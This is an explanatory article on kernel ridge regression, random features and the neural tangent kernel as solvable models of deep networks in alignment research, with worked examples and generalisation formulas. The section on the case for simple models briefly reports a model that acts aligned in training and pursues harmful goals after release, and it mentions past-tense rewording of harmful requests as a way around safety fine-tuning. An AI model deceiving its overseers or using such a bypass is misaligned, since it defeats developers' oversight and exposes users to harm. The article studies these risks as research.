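# Kernel and random-feature models as simplified models of deep networks in alignment research

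## Feature maps, kernels and the case for simple models

Kernel models and random-feature models are machine-learning methods in which a fixed rule turns each input into a list of numbers, and a linear function fitted to examples turns that list into an output. Statisticians studied these methods thoroughly before deep neural networks became dominant in the field. Some researchers now use them to learn about large neural networks, because a linear fit has an exact solution, whereas nobody can solve a large network on paper. Some of this work is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system try to do what people want.

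A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters; a large language model has billions of them. The network is trained on a training set, a collection of example inputs paired with the desired outputs, or labels. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the labels. A small gap on the training set is weak evidence of success, because a network can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore measure test error, the error on inputs that were not used in training. These inputs normally come from the same source as the training set, so a low test error does not guarantee a low error on other kinds of input.

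Developers build a language model in two phases. Pretraining, which is long and expensive, fits the network to predict enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers to users' questions or human judgements of which answer is better. Most alignment methods in use are forms of fine-tuning. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that these methods all act on the data, and so affect the model's behaviour only indirectly.

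### A linear fit on fixed features

*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) divides many learning methods into two steps, featurisation and training. Featurisation applies a feature map φ, a function that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x). For an email filter, the list might contain the counts of certain words. Training then chooses one weight per feature, and the prediction is the weighted sum f(x) = w · φ(x). The feature map can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but training does not change it.

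Ridge regression is a standard way to choose the weights. It minimises the sum of squared errors on the training set plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ (yᵢ − w · φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

The number λ, the ridge, sets the strength of the penalty. The best w always turns out to be a combination of the feature lists of the training inputs, since any part of w at right angles to all of them would add to the penalty without changing a single fitted value. That observation allows a change of variables. Define the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), a similarity score between two inputs. The prediction then becomes

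f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹ y

where X stands for the n training inputs and y for their labels. K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x, X) is the row of similarities between the new input x and each training input. This is kernel ridge regression. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula, which needs only similarities, and so the feature list may be infinitely long. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), corresponds to just such an infinite list.

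The prediction is also linear in the training labels, and anyone who knows the kernel can compute each label's weight for any new input before seeing the label.

### Two training points by hand

Suppose the training set has two points, the input 0 with label 1 and the input 1 with label 3. Take the feature map φ(x) = (1, x), so that k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. The similarities are k(0, 0) = 1, k(0, 1) = 1 and k(1, 1) = 2, so K has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

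With no ridge, the inverse of K has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying it by the labels (1, 3) gives the coefficients −1 and 2. The prediction is −1 times the similarity to the first point plus 2 times the similarity to the second:

f(x) = −1 · 1 + 2 · (1 + x) = 1 + 2x

This is the straight line through both points. With λ = 1, the matrix K + λI has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and its inverse is one fifth of the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). The coefficients become 0 and 1. The prediction becomes the flatter line f(x) = 1 + x, which has smaller weights but misses the second label by 1.

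If we replace the feature map with φ(x) = (1, x²), K stays the same because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the coefficients stay the same too. Only the similarities to new inputs change, and the prediction without a ridge becomes 1 + 2x².

| Input | Features (1, x), no ridge | Features (1, x²), no ridge | Features (1, x), λ = 1 | Features (1, x²), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
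| 0 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 21 | 201 | 11 | 101 |

The two models without a ridge make the same predictions on the training set, but their predictions at the input 10 differ almost tenfold. No calculation that uses only the training inputs and labels could distinguish them. For the straight-line model without a ridge, the prediction at 10 is −9 times the first label plus 10 times the second, so an error of 0.1 in the second label changes the prediction by 1.

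### Random features

Kernel ridge regression is hard to use on large datasets because the table K has a row and a column for every training example, so half a million examples produce 250 billion entries. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed replacing the long or infinite feature list behind a kernel with a short random one whose inner products are nearly the same.

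Their main method covers kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Gaussian kernel. They draw a random vector ω from the probability distribution given by the kernel's Fourier transform, then record two features for every input, cos(ω · x) and sin(ω · x). By the cosine difference identity, the inner product of these features for x and x′ is cos(ω · (x − x′)), and its average over all draws is exactly k(x, x′). A single draw gives a crude estimate, so they average over D draws. For any given pair of inputs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2), so about 1,060 draws are enough to come within 0.1 with 99% confidence. They then fit an ordinary ridge regression to the random features.

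On a census dataset with 18,000 examples, the wave-shaped random features took 36 seconds and reached an error of 5%, against 13 minutes and 9% for an exact support vector machine, a widely used kernel method. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, the exact method took 44 hours to reach 2.2%, while the wave-shaped features reached only 11.6%. A second kind of random feature, which records the cell of a randomly placed grid into which an input falls, matched the exact method's 2.2% in 25 minutes. According to Rahimi and Recht, the wave-shaped features suit tasks that need smooth interpolation, while the grid features suit tasks where memorising local detail helps. Choosing a random feature map therefore means assuming something about the target function.

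Theorists later took up the same construction for a different reason. Write the prediction as

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(x; θᵢ)

and it is a neural network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron computes a function σ with its own inner parameters θᵢ, which the designer draws at random and freezes. Training adjusts only the outer weights aᵢ. Mei and colleagues treat this random-feature model both as an approximation to kernel ridge regression and as a stylised model of a network in the lazy regime, in which the parameters move so little that a linear approximation to the network stays accurate. For a class of high-dimensional problems, they proved that the smaller of two numbers, the neurons and the training examples, limits what the model can learn. Once neurons outnumber examples by a wide enough margin, adding more barely changes the test error. They are more guarded about the link to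 real networks. The features of a linearised network depend on one another in a way that independent random draws do not, and they expect key properties to carry over to suitable classes of such networks, without a general proof.

### The argument for simple models in alignment research

A speed-up for support vector machines is an unlikely place to look for help with AI safety. The argument that leads there has four premises:

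1. The safety of an AI system turns on its behaviour outside its training data.
2. Tests cannot cover all of that behaviour.
3. A theory that could cover the rest needs a model that someone can solve.
4. The simple, solvable model shares with the real network the mechanism that matters.

Different authors supply different parts of the case for simple models. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, illustrates why behaviour outside the training data matters. In its example, a game-playing agent learns to fetch a coin that always lies at the end of the level. The training data fit "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" equally well, so what the agent does when someone moves the coin depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others. In the worked example, the inductive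 bias can be written down explicitly as the kernel and the ridge, but nobody can do this for a large network.

The same thought underlies the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched in July 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, total funding reached £27 million, and learning theory was among the fields that received grants. Applications have since closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The fund's agenda for the field, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, starts from the observation that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, since infinitely many functions match the data there and differ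 elsewhere. The worst case it describes is a model that behaves just like an aligned one throughout training and pursues harmful goals after release.

Even wide testing may miss such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail, and notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around safety fine-tuning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers simulate how people will use a new model, publish the rates of misbehaviour they expect, and compare these with what happens after release. Models that use tools remain the hardest case, since a faithful simulation may have to rebuild outside systems whose state keeps changing. Such forecasts narrow the gap in testing, but they help less with failures that are too rare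 to appear in the simulation or that occur only in circumstances unlike those simulated, which are the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for solvable models. Simon and colleagues argue that nothing about a network's training is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter and gradient, but that training is hard to understand because so many parts interact. Physicists handled the same difficulty by solving simpler systems, such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, and applying the intuition to systems they could not solve. For deep learning, Simon and colleagues name two standard simplified models. Deep linear networks have realistic, nonlinear training dynamics but can only represent linear functions of their input. Kernel methods can learn nonlinear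 functions of the input, while their training dynamics are linear and therefore easy to analyze. This makes kernels the more natural choice for researchers who want to know what a trained system will do on a new input.

UK AISI sees the same need in safety research. In its agenda, it complains that most explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are post hoc, and it asks for the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable outcome of training. It wants solvable settings in general, though, not kernel models in particular. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who also want a mathematical science of alignment, cite results on kernel regression as part of what researchers already know, but they build their own argument on singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. So the need for a solvable model is not by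 itself a reason to choose kernels.

### Does the simple model share the mechanism?

Even if everything up to this point is true, the formula for kernel ridge regression might apply only to kernel ridge regression. Extending it to networks depends on the claim that the two share a mechanism, which is the claim people dispute.

How closely a simple model must resemble a deep network depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. If a surprising behaviour of language models also appears in a linear fit on fixed features, then the behaviour does not require planning, deception or anything else peculiar to large networks. That is worth knowing even if the resemblance is loose. A numerical forecast for a real network requires a much closer resemblance, and a reassurance about safety requires the closest. A proof that a training method is safe in the simple model is worth little if the real network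 can go wrong in additional ways, and a real network can change its features during training, unlike the simple model, whose features are fixed by construction.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory but report evidence in both directions. They cite findings that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime, but they also call linearised networks unrealistic in critical ways, chiefly because they lack feature learning. They answer the complaint that theorists study objects far more primitive than a language model by saying that partial theories are already useful. Their examples include rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, and methods that trace a model's output back to particular training examples using the neural tangent kernel, a kernel that takes a network's gradients as features. This is a fair answer, but engineers can check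 such tools directly on large models. A prediction about untested circumstances can't be checked this way, so it depends much more on the simple model and the real network sharing a mechanism. UK AISI concedes a significant gap between typical training and its theoretical models, and wants either reasonable assurance that the gap is harmless or a theory that closes it.

Alignment researchers' enthusiasm for kernels was limited from early on. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a training programme for alignment theorists, was motivated by the search for the right notion of simplicity for neural networks. Program length is the wrong measure because the parity function, which reports whether a string contains an odd number of ones, takes one line of code but is hard for a network to learn. A kernel provides an exact alternative by ranking functions by how readily the model learns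 them. The post's verdict on what this means for alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much." The kernel ranks wave-like functions of the input, and nobody knows how to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive in terms of those functions. The post suggests a more modest use for the kernel, which is to check whether a network treats a picture of a lion in the snow as closer to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass.

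In the discussion below the post, one author compared the kernel's predictions with those of a small network trained on five data points. The first few comparisons looked right, but later ones were plainly wrong, and the author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a bug in the code. This shows how easily a few successful checks can mislead, though it doesn't refute the theory. Participants also disagreed about what sharing a mechanism should mean. One side held that a theory only needs to predict a network's outputs correctly, whatever happens inside the network. The other replied that the changing internal features are part of why networks work, so a theory without them would probably get the outputs wrong too.

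In a short post titled *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, alignment researcher Dmitry Vaintrob discusses linear regression's track record as a model of deep networks. It reproduces, with surprising accuracy, several large-scale patterns in how networks generalise, including double descent (test error that rises and then falls again as models grow) and the scaling of error with size. Vaintrob nevertheless expresses suspicion of anyone who uses linear regression to reason about networks, which are not linear.

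Vaintrob's tentative explanation rests on four assumptions. A network's internal workings split, at least locally, into many features that each occupy a low-dimensional space. Within each space, the data vary fairly smoothly. The signal the network must learn is roughly linear over short distances. Finally, a typical change to the weights noticeably affects only a small cluster of similar inputs. Under these assumptions, each small piece of learning is a linear regression on a local batch of data, and the whole would share some of the properties of linear regression.

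Vaintrob calls the post a "hot take", reports more confidence in the separate assumptions than in the overall picture, and says the track record is mostly limited to fairly shallow networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits or modular addition. Even if the explanation is right, it only partly supports kernel models. It predicts that a collection of different regressions, at different levels of detail, should describe a network better than any single one, whereas a kernel model is a single regression. It also takes the low-dimensional features as given and does not explain how the network came to have them.

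## How a neural network turns into a linear model

Vaintrob's explanation takes a network's features as given. A standard way to get a fixed feature map from any particular network is to differentiate its output with respect to its parameters.

### Gradients as features

Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on the input x when its parameters, gathered into one long list, are θ. Training starts from some list θ₀. As long as θ stays near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

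f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the output on x changes when that parameter alone changes. The right-hand side is the linearised model. It is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input x, as Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*. It is therefore a linear fit on fixed features, with φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) as the feature map and the parameter change θ − θ₀ as the weights, so a network with a billion parameters has a billion features. The only addition is the starting output f(x; θ₀), which stays constant as θ changes.

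Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel of these features the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at those inputs, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). If it is large and positive, a training step that raises the output on x will also raise the output on x′.

### A network with two hidden neurons

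Consider a network that takes a pair of numbers x and computes

f(x) = b₁ max(a₁ · x, 0) + b₂ max(a₂ · x, 0)

The function max(z, 0), or ReLU, makes each neuron active when its weighted sum is positive and silent otherwise. Suppose the random starting values are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1, −1), b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1. The derivative with respect to an outer weight b is the activation of its neuron. The derivative with respect to an inner weight pair a is b times x if the neuron is active, and zero if it is silent. For the inputs p = (2, 1) and q = (1, 2), this gives six features each:

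| Input | Starting output | Features from b₁, b₂ | Features from a₁ | Features from a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = (2, 1) | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| q = (1, 2) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The inner products are Θ(p, p) = 15, Θ(p, q) = 6 and Θ(q, q) = 6.

Suppose a training step on p alone adds 0.01 times p's features to the parameters. In the linearised model, the output rises from 1 to 1.15 on p and from 1 to 1.06 on q. In the real network, it rises to 1.1505 and 1.0608. With a step ten times as large, the linearised model gives 2.5 and 1.6, while the real network gives 2.55 and 1.68. The error is a hundred times as large because the linearised model leaves out terms that are quadratic in the parameter change.

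If we freeze the inner weights, only the first two features of each input remain. These are the neurons' activations, which do not depend on b₁ or b₂, so the network is exactly linear in the parameters we still train. Because the frozen weights were drawn at random, this is the random-feature model of the previous section. Its kernel values for the three pairs are 5, 2 and 1, the outer layer's share of the totals 15, 6 and 6. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the inner layer's share is also a random-feature kernel in a network with one hidden layer, because each neuron's contribution depends only on its own random weights, which is not true in deeper networks.

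### How outputs change during training

Take the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and gradient descent with very small steps, measuring time so that the learning rate is one. The parameters then move at the rate −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output on any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to its current error and its similarity to x. This equation is exact for any differentiable network of any size, but only if one recomputes Θ from the current parameters at every moment, which makes it nearly useless as it stands. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the obstacles: the kernel is a sum over parameters that may number in the trillions, it changes as they change, and it depends on the random starting point. In the linearised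 model the gradients never change, so Θ is constant and the equation can be solved.

If u is the list of outputs on the training inputs, y is the list of targets, and K is the matrix of NTK values between pairs of training inputs, then du/dt = −K(u − y). Because K is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and it scales each one by its eigenvalue λ. The part of the error u − y along each eigenvector shrinks by the factor exp(−λt), independently of the rest.

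For p and q, K has the rows (15, 6) and (6, 6). Its eigenvalues are 18, along the direction (2, 1), and 3, along the direction (1, −2). Let the label of p be 4 and that of q be 0. Both outputs start at 1, so they have to change by (3, −1), which happens to equal (2, 1) + (1, −2). The solution is

u(t) = (4, 0) − exp(−18t) (2, 1) − exp(−3t) (1, −2)

At t = 0.1, 17% of the error along (2, 1) remains, compared with 74% of the error along (1, −2). The output on q has risen from 1 to 1.32, away from its label of 0, because the larger error on p dominates at first, and reducing it also raises the output on q. The output on q moves back toward 0 later, as the error along the slower direction, (1, −2), shrinks.

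This unevenness is known as spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues see it as a reason to stop training early, because the directions with small eigenvalues tend to be the noisy ones, and a network stopped early enough has hardly begun to fit them. With a Gaussian kernel, for instance, these directions are the rapidly oscillating functions.

If training continues until the errors vanish, and K has an inverse, the linearised model ends at

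f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f(X; θ₀))

This is kernel ridge regression as the ridge penalty goes to zero. It fits the difference between the labels and the network's initial outputs, then adds the initial output back to each prediction.

On the new input (1, 0), where the toy network starts at 0, the formula gives 1.89. Freezing the inner weights makes the kernel smaller, and the formula then gives 4. Both versions fit the two labels perfectly and start from the same weights, so the difference comes entirely from which layers train.

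If we insert the linearised model's final parameters into the real network, the network outputs 2.27 on p, whereas the linearised model outputs 4. Most of the shortfall comes from the second neuron, which contributes 1.67 in the linear formula but has become inactive on p in the real network. A network with two neurons has to change each of its weights a lot to fit two labels. The theorems about the NTK concern networks that can fit their labels with only small changes to each weight.

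### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot and colleagues study networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. All weights start as independent standard normal draws, and each neuron's weighted sum carries a factor 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons that feed it, so that signals keep a steady size as n grows. The hidden layers then become infinitely wide, one after another. Two theorems follow:

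1. At the start of training, the NTK, which in a finite network depends on the random draw, converges to a single deterministic kernel. Only the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights affect it.
2. The NTK stays at that limit during training, over any period in which the accumulated error remains bounded. For squared loss this holds over any fixed period.

The second theorem assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which rules out ReLU. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler doubt that this condition is needed, and they used ReLU in their experiments. In those experiments, the kernel of a four-layer network grew visibly over 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

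In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended the result to the whole of training. They assume squared loss, hidden layers of equal width n, a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalues and a learning rate below a certain threshold. Under these assumptions, with probability as close to one as desired, the outputs of the network and its linearised model never differ by more than a constant times 1/√n. The team also trained a wide convolutional network, with 1,024 channels per layer, and its linearised version on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two stayed close in outputs and accuracy throughout training. In other tests the mismatch shrank with width but grew with the size of the dataset, so a width that is enough for a few hundred examples may be too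 small for a much larger set.

A wide network can learn even though each of its parameters barely moves. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) analyzes a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a factor 1/√m in front of the sum. Each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, but there are m of them, so the total distance moved does not shrink as m grows. The slope of the output doesn't shrink either, because m contributions add up. The curvature does shrink, because the inner weights of different neurons don't interact and each one's second derivative carries the factor 1/√m. The curvature in any direction is therefore at most of order 1/√m, so as the network gets wider, its output gets closer to a linear function of its parameters over the distance they move in training.

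These results assume squared loss, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, which scores the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Fitting a hard label perfectly under cross-entropy requires probability one, so the raw outputs must grow without limit, which eventually takes any network away from its linearised model. Lee and colleagues saw this mismatch late in training. Plenk and colleagues proved that wide networks stay close to their linearised models if training either penalises distance from the starting parameters or uses soft labels that leave every class some probability. The NTK still determines the end point, but the exponential decay along each direction is specific to squared loss.

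### Output scale and the lazy regime

Even a model with one parameter can be in the lazy regime, so a wide network is not required. For example, the model h(w) = w² − 1 starts at w = 1 with output 0. We multiply its output by a scale factor α and train αh(w) to output 3. The linearised version around w = 1 is 2α(w − 1), which reaches 3 at w = 1 + 3/(2α).

| Scale α | w that fits the label | w that fits it in the linearised model | Real output at that w | Growth of the kernel during training |
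|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 300% |
| 10 | 1.140 | 1.15 | 3.225 | 30% |
| 100 | 1.0149 | 1.015 | 3.0225 | 3% |

At α = 100, w² − 1 has to reach only 0.03, and the parabola is almost straight over such a short range.

Chizat and colleagues made this into a general criterion. For squared loss, training is lazy when the following ratio is much smaller than one:

(starting error) × (curvature of the output in the parameters) / (slope of the output)²

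Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α, provided the starting error stays bounded. In the example, the ratio is 1.5/α. Subtracting the network's initial output keeps the starting error bounded because training then begins from an output of zero. Essentially any smooth model then becomes lazy when α is large enough.

The same criterion shows why width alone doesn't make a network behave like a linear model. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a factor c in front of the sum, the curvature is of order c and the squared slope is of order mc², so their quotient is of order 1/(mc). As the network widens, this quotient goes to zero if c = 1/√m, the usual choice in NTK theory, but stays of order 1 if c = 1/m. In the second case, the neurons keep moving even at infinite width, and the features change. *Statistical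 Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the regime as determined jointly by the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width.

Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain the networks Jacot studied. Those networks start with nonzero outputs and an error that does not shrink with width, so the ratio can become small only if the curvature does. They also prove that the NTK is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, and they give examples of very wide networks whose NTK is not constant, such as those with a nonlinear function on the final output or a narrow layer in the middle. These results correct the explanation of why wide networks linearise, but they don't show that width alone is sufficient, since the argument for one hidden layer relies on the factor 1/√m.

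Lazy training can also reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, first normally and then at α = 10⁷, where they are effectively linear. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other. They conclude that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of such networks. But part of the drop is a failure of optimisation. The linear versions reached only 61% and 55% on their own training images, and some of their eigenvalues are so small that gradient descent would take impractically long to fit all the training data. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) avoided gradient descent by computing the infinite-width NTK of an 11-layer convolutional network exactly and solving the regression. This reached 77% accuracy, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network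 trained without extras such as batch normalisation. The accuracy lost by fixing the features therefore depends heavily on the architecture and the fitting method.

### Four kernels that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject use at least four different kernels, sometimes under the same name. The oldest, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, goes back to Radford Neal in 1994. The output of a wide random network is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its outputs on any set of inputs are jointly normal. The NNGP kernel is the covariance of the outputs on two inputs. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) extended it to deep networks, computing each layer's covariance from that of the layer below. The kernel describes untrained networks, but one can still predict with it by averaging the random functions that agree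 with the labels. This average is the kernel ridge regression prediction, with the variance of the label noise as the ridge.

One of the two terms in the infinite-width NTK is the NNGP kernel, which represents learning in the last layer. Jacot and colleagues attribute the other term to learning in the layers below. In a finite network, such as the two-neuron example, the empirical NTK corresponds to the infinite-width NTK, and the kernel of last-layer activations corresponds to the NNGP kernel.

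| Kernel | How it scores two inputs | Frozen | Trained | Can pretraining enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP | Covariance of outputs over random, infinitely wide networks | All layers but the last | The last layer only, or nothing in the Bayesian use | No |
| Infinite-width NTK | Average inner product of gradients at a random start | No layer, though the features stay fixed | All layers | No |
| Empirical NTK | Inner product of one finite network's gradients at given parameters | The gradients, if one uses the linearised model | All parameters, or whichever ones fine-tuning adjusts | Yes, through the given parameters |
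| Last-layer activations | Inner product of one finite network's final hidden activations | Everything below the output layer | The output layer only | Yes, through the frozen layers |

Even without pretraining, the finite and infinite versions give different results. Lee, Xiao and colleagues predicted the training of finite networks more accurately from the empirical NTK at initialization than from the infinite-width NTK. In their measurements on networks of width n, random initialization put the kernel about 1/√n away from its limit, and training then changed it by about 1/n. The infinite-width kernel can still perform better on a task. Arora and colleagues found that random features taken from networks of practical size did much worse on CIFAR-10 than the exact infinite-width kernel.

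The last column of the table matters most for fine-tuning. The two infinite-width kernels do not depend on the pretraining data, so they cannot capture what a language model learned from its text, but the empirical NTK at the pretrained parameters can. However, the theorems of Jacot and Lee assume random starting weights, so they do not guarantee that this kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues applies at any starting point and depends partly on the starting error. Other things being equal, a pretrained network that starts with low error on the new task should therefore stay closer to its linearised model than one that starts with high error. Researchers have to measure how close real models stay.

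## Predicting test error from a formula

The exact solution of a kernel regression gives the predictions for one training set, but not how accurate they will be on new inputs. A researcher could draw many training sets, fit a model to each and average the test errors. For kernel ridge regression, a formula gives this average test error directly from the kernel, the target function, the label noise, the ridge and the number of training examples.

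### The directions of a kernel

Take the feature lists of a very large number of inputs and find the perpendicular directions in feature space along which they vary most. Let gᵢ(x) be the position of x along the i-th direction, rescaled so that its mean square over all inputs is one. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the mean square before rescaling. The kernel is then a weighted sum over directions:

k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(x′)

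The functions gᵢ are defined over the full distribution of inputs, so they do not depend on which examples are in the training set. The eigenvectors in the previous section did, because they were computed from the table of similarities between training inputs.

The target function can also be written as Σ vᵢ gᵢ(x), where vᵢ² is the target's power in direction i. These powers add up to the target's mean square, which is also the error of a model that always predicts zero.

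### The equation for kappa

Let n be the number of training examples and ρ the ridge divided by n. The effective regularisation κ is the positive number that solves

1 = ρ/κ + (1/n) Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The right-hand side falls as κ grows, so there is only one solution. More examples make κ smaller, and a larger ridge makes it bigger.

The fraction inside the sum, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), is the share of the coefficient vᵢ that the fitted function recovers, averaged over training sets. The share is 91% when a direction's eigenvalue is ten times κ, 50% when it equals κ, and 9% when it is a tenth of κ. So κ works as a soft threshold. The model learns directions with eigenvalues well above κ and learns little of those with eigenvalues well below it.

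With unlimited data, ridge regression shrinks each coefficient by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ). Directions with small eigenvalues shrink most, because producing a given output along them takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. Mei and colleagues proved, for the class of problems they study, that training on finite data has nearly the same effect as training on unlimited data with a larger ridge, κ. This κ stays positive even when the actual ridge is zero, provided the kernel has more directions than there are training examples.

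The extra ridge comes from the weak directions. Each of them adds a little to every entry of the table K. These additions are all positive on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, so they accumulate there, while off the diagonal their signs vary and they mostly cancel. Their total is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is what a ridge adds to K. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, show that when a wide gap separates strong eigenvalues from weak ones, the weak ones raise ρ by their sum divided by n.

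Multiplying the equation by n shows that, with no ridge, the shares Lᵢ add up to n, the number of training examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves that this rule holds exactly for every kernel. No kernel is therefore good at learning everything, because raising one eigenvalue improves learning in its own direction and can only worsen it in the others. The paper applies the rule to the parity function. For strings of 21 bits, any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings, to cut the error to a quarter of its starting value.

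Suppose a kernel has 10 strong directions with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001, and we train on 100 examples with no ridge. The equation gives κ = 0.109. The model recovers 90% of each strong direction and 0.9% of each weak one. These fractions add up to 100, the number of training examples, and the weak directions account for 91 of that total because there are so many of them.

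### From kappa to test error

If the label noise has variance σ², the average test error is

test error = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²)

This version assumes that the test labels are noisy too. The sum in the second bracket is the signal that the average fit misses. The factor in front accounts for differences between training sets. It is greater than one because the model fits some of the noise and unlearned signal as if they were patterns in directions it can learn. Noise has exactly the same effect in the formula as target power in a direction with L = 0.

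In the example, a noiseless target of power 1 has a test error of 0.011 if it lies in the strong directions and 1.08 if in the weak ones. The second figure is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Simon and colleagues found that for any direction with a small enough eigenvalue, the first few training examples increase the error. With no ridge, this happens when the eigenvalue is less than half the average eigenvalue, with each eigenvalue weighted by its own size.

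Two kernels with the same eigenvalues can therefore perform very differently on the same task, depending on how much of the target lies in the directions with large eigenvalues. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020), the NTK of a two-layer network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with fewer examples than it needs to tell 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues for the two tasks are almost identical, but the 0-or-1 labels have more of their power in the top few directions. The formula closely matched the measured errors on both tasks.

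Peter Sollich derived an early version of the formula in 2001 for Gaussian process regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived it in 2020 with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and connected it to the NTK. Jacot and co-workers reached equivalent results the same year using random matrix theory. Simon and colleagues derived it with little more than linear algebra, because the budget rule determines κ. They also tested the predictions on finite networks with four hidden layers and found good agreement even with layers only 20 neurons wide. The budget rule is a theorem, but neither their derivation of the test error nor the replica method is rigorous.

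### Double descent

Canatar and colleagues solve the case in which a finite number of eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Ordinary linear regression on uncorrelated inputs is one instance. Take 100 eigenvalues of 1, no ridge, a target of power 1 and label noise with variance 0.1. With fewer than 100 examples, the budget splits evenly, so L = n/100 and the test error is

(1 − n/100) + 0.1/(1 − n/100)

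With more than 100 examples, κ is zero, L is 1 and the test error is 0.1 × n/(n − 100).

| Examples | Share learned, L | Missed signal, (1 − L)² | Factor in front | Test error, no ridge | Test error, ridge of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

(The middle three columns describe the model without a ridge.)

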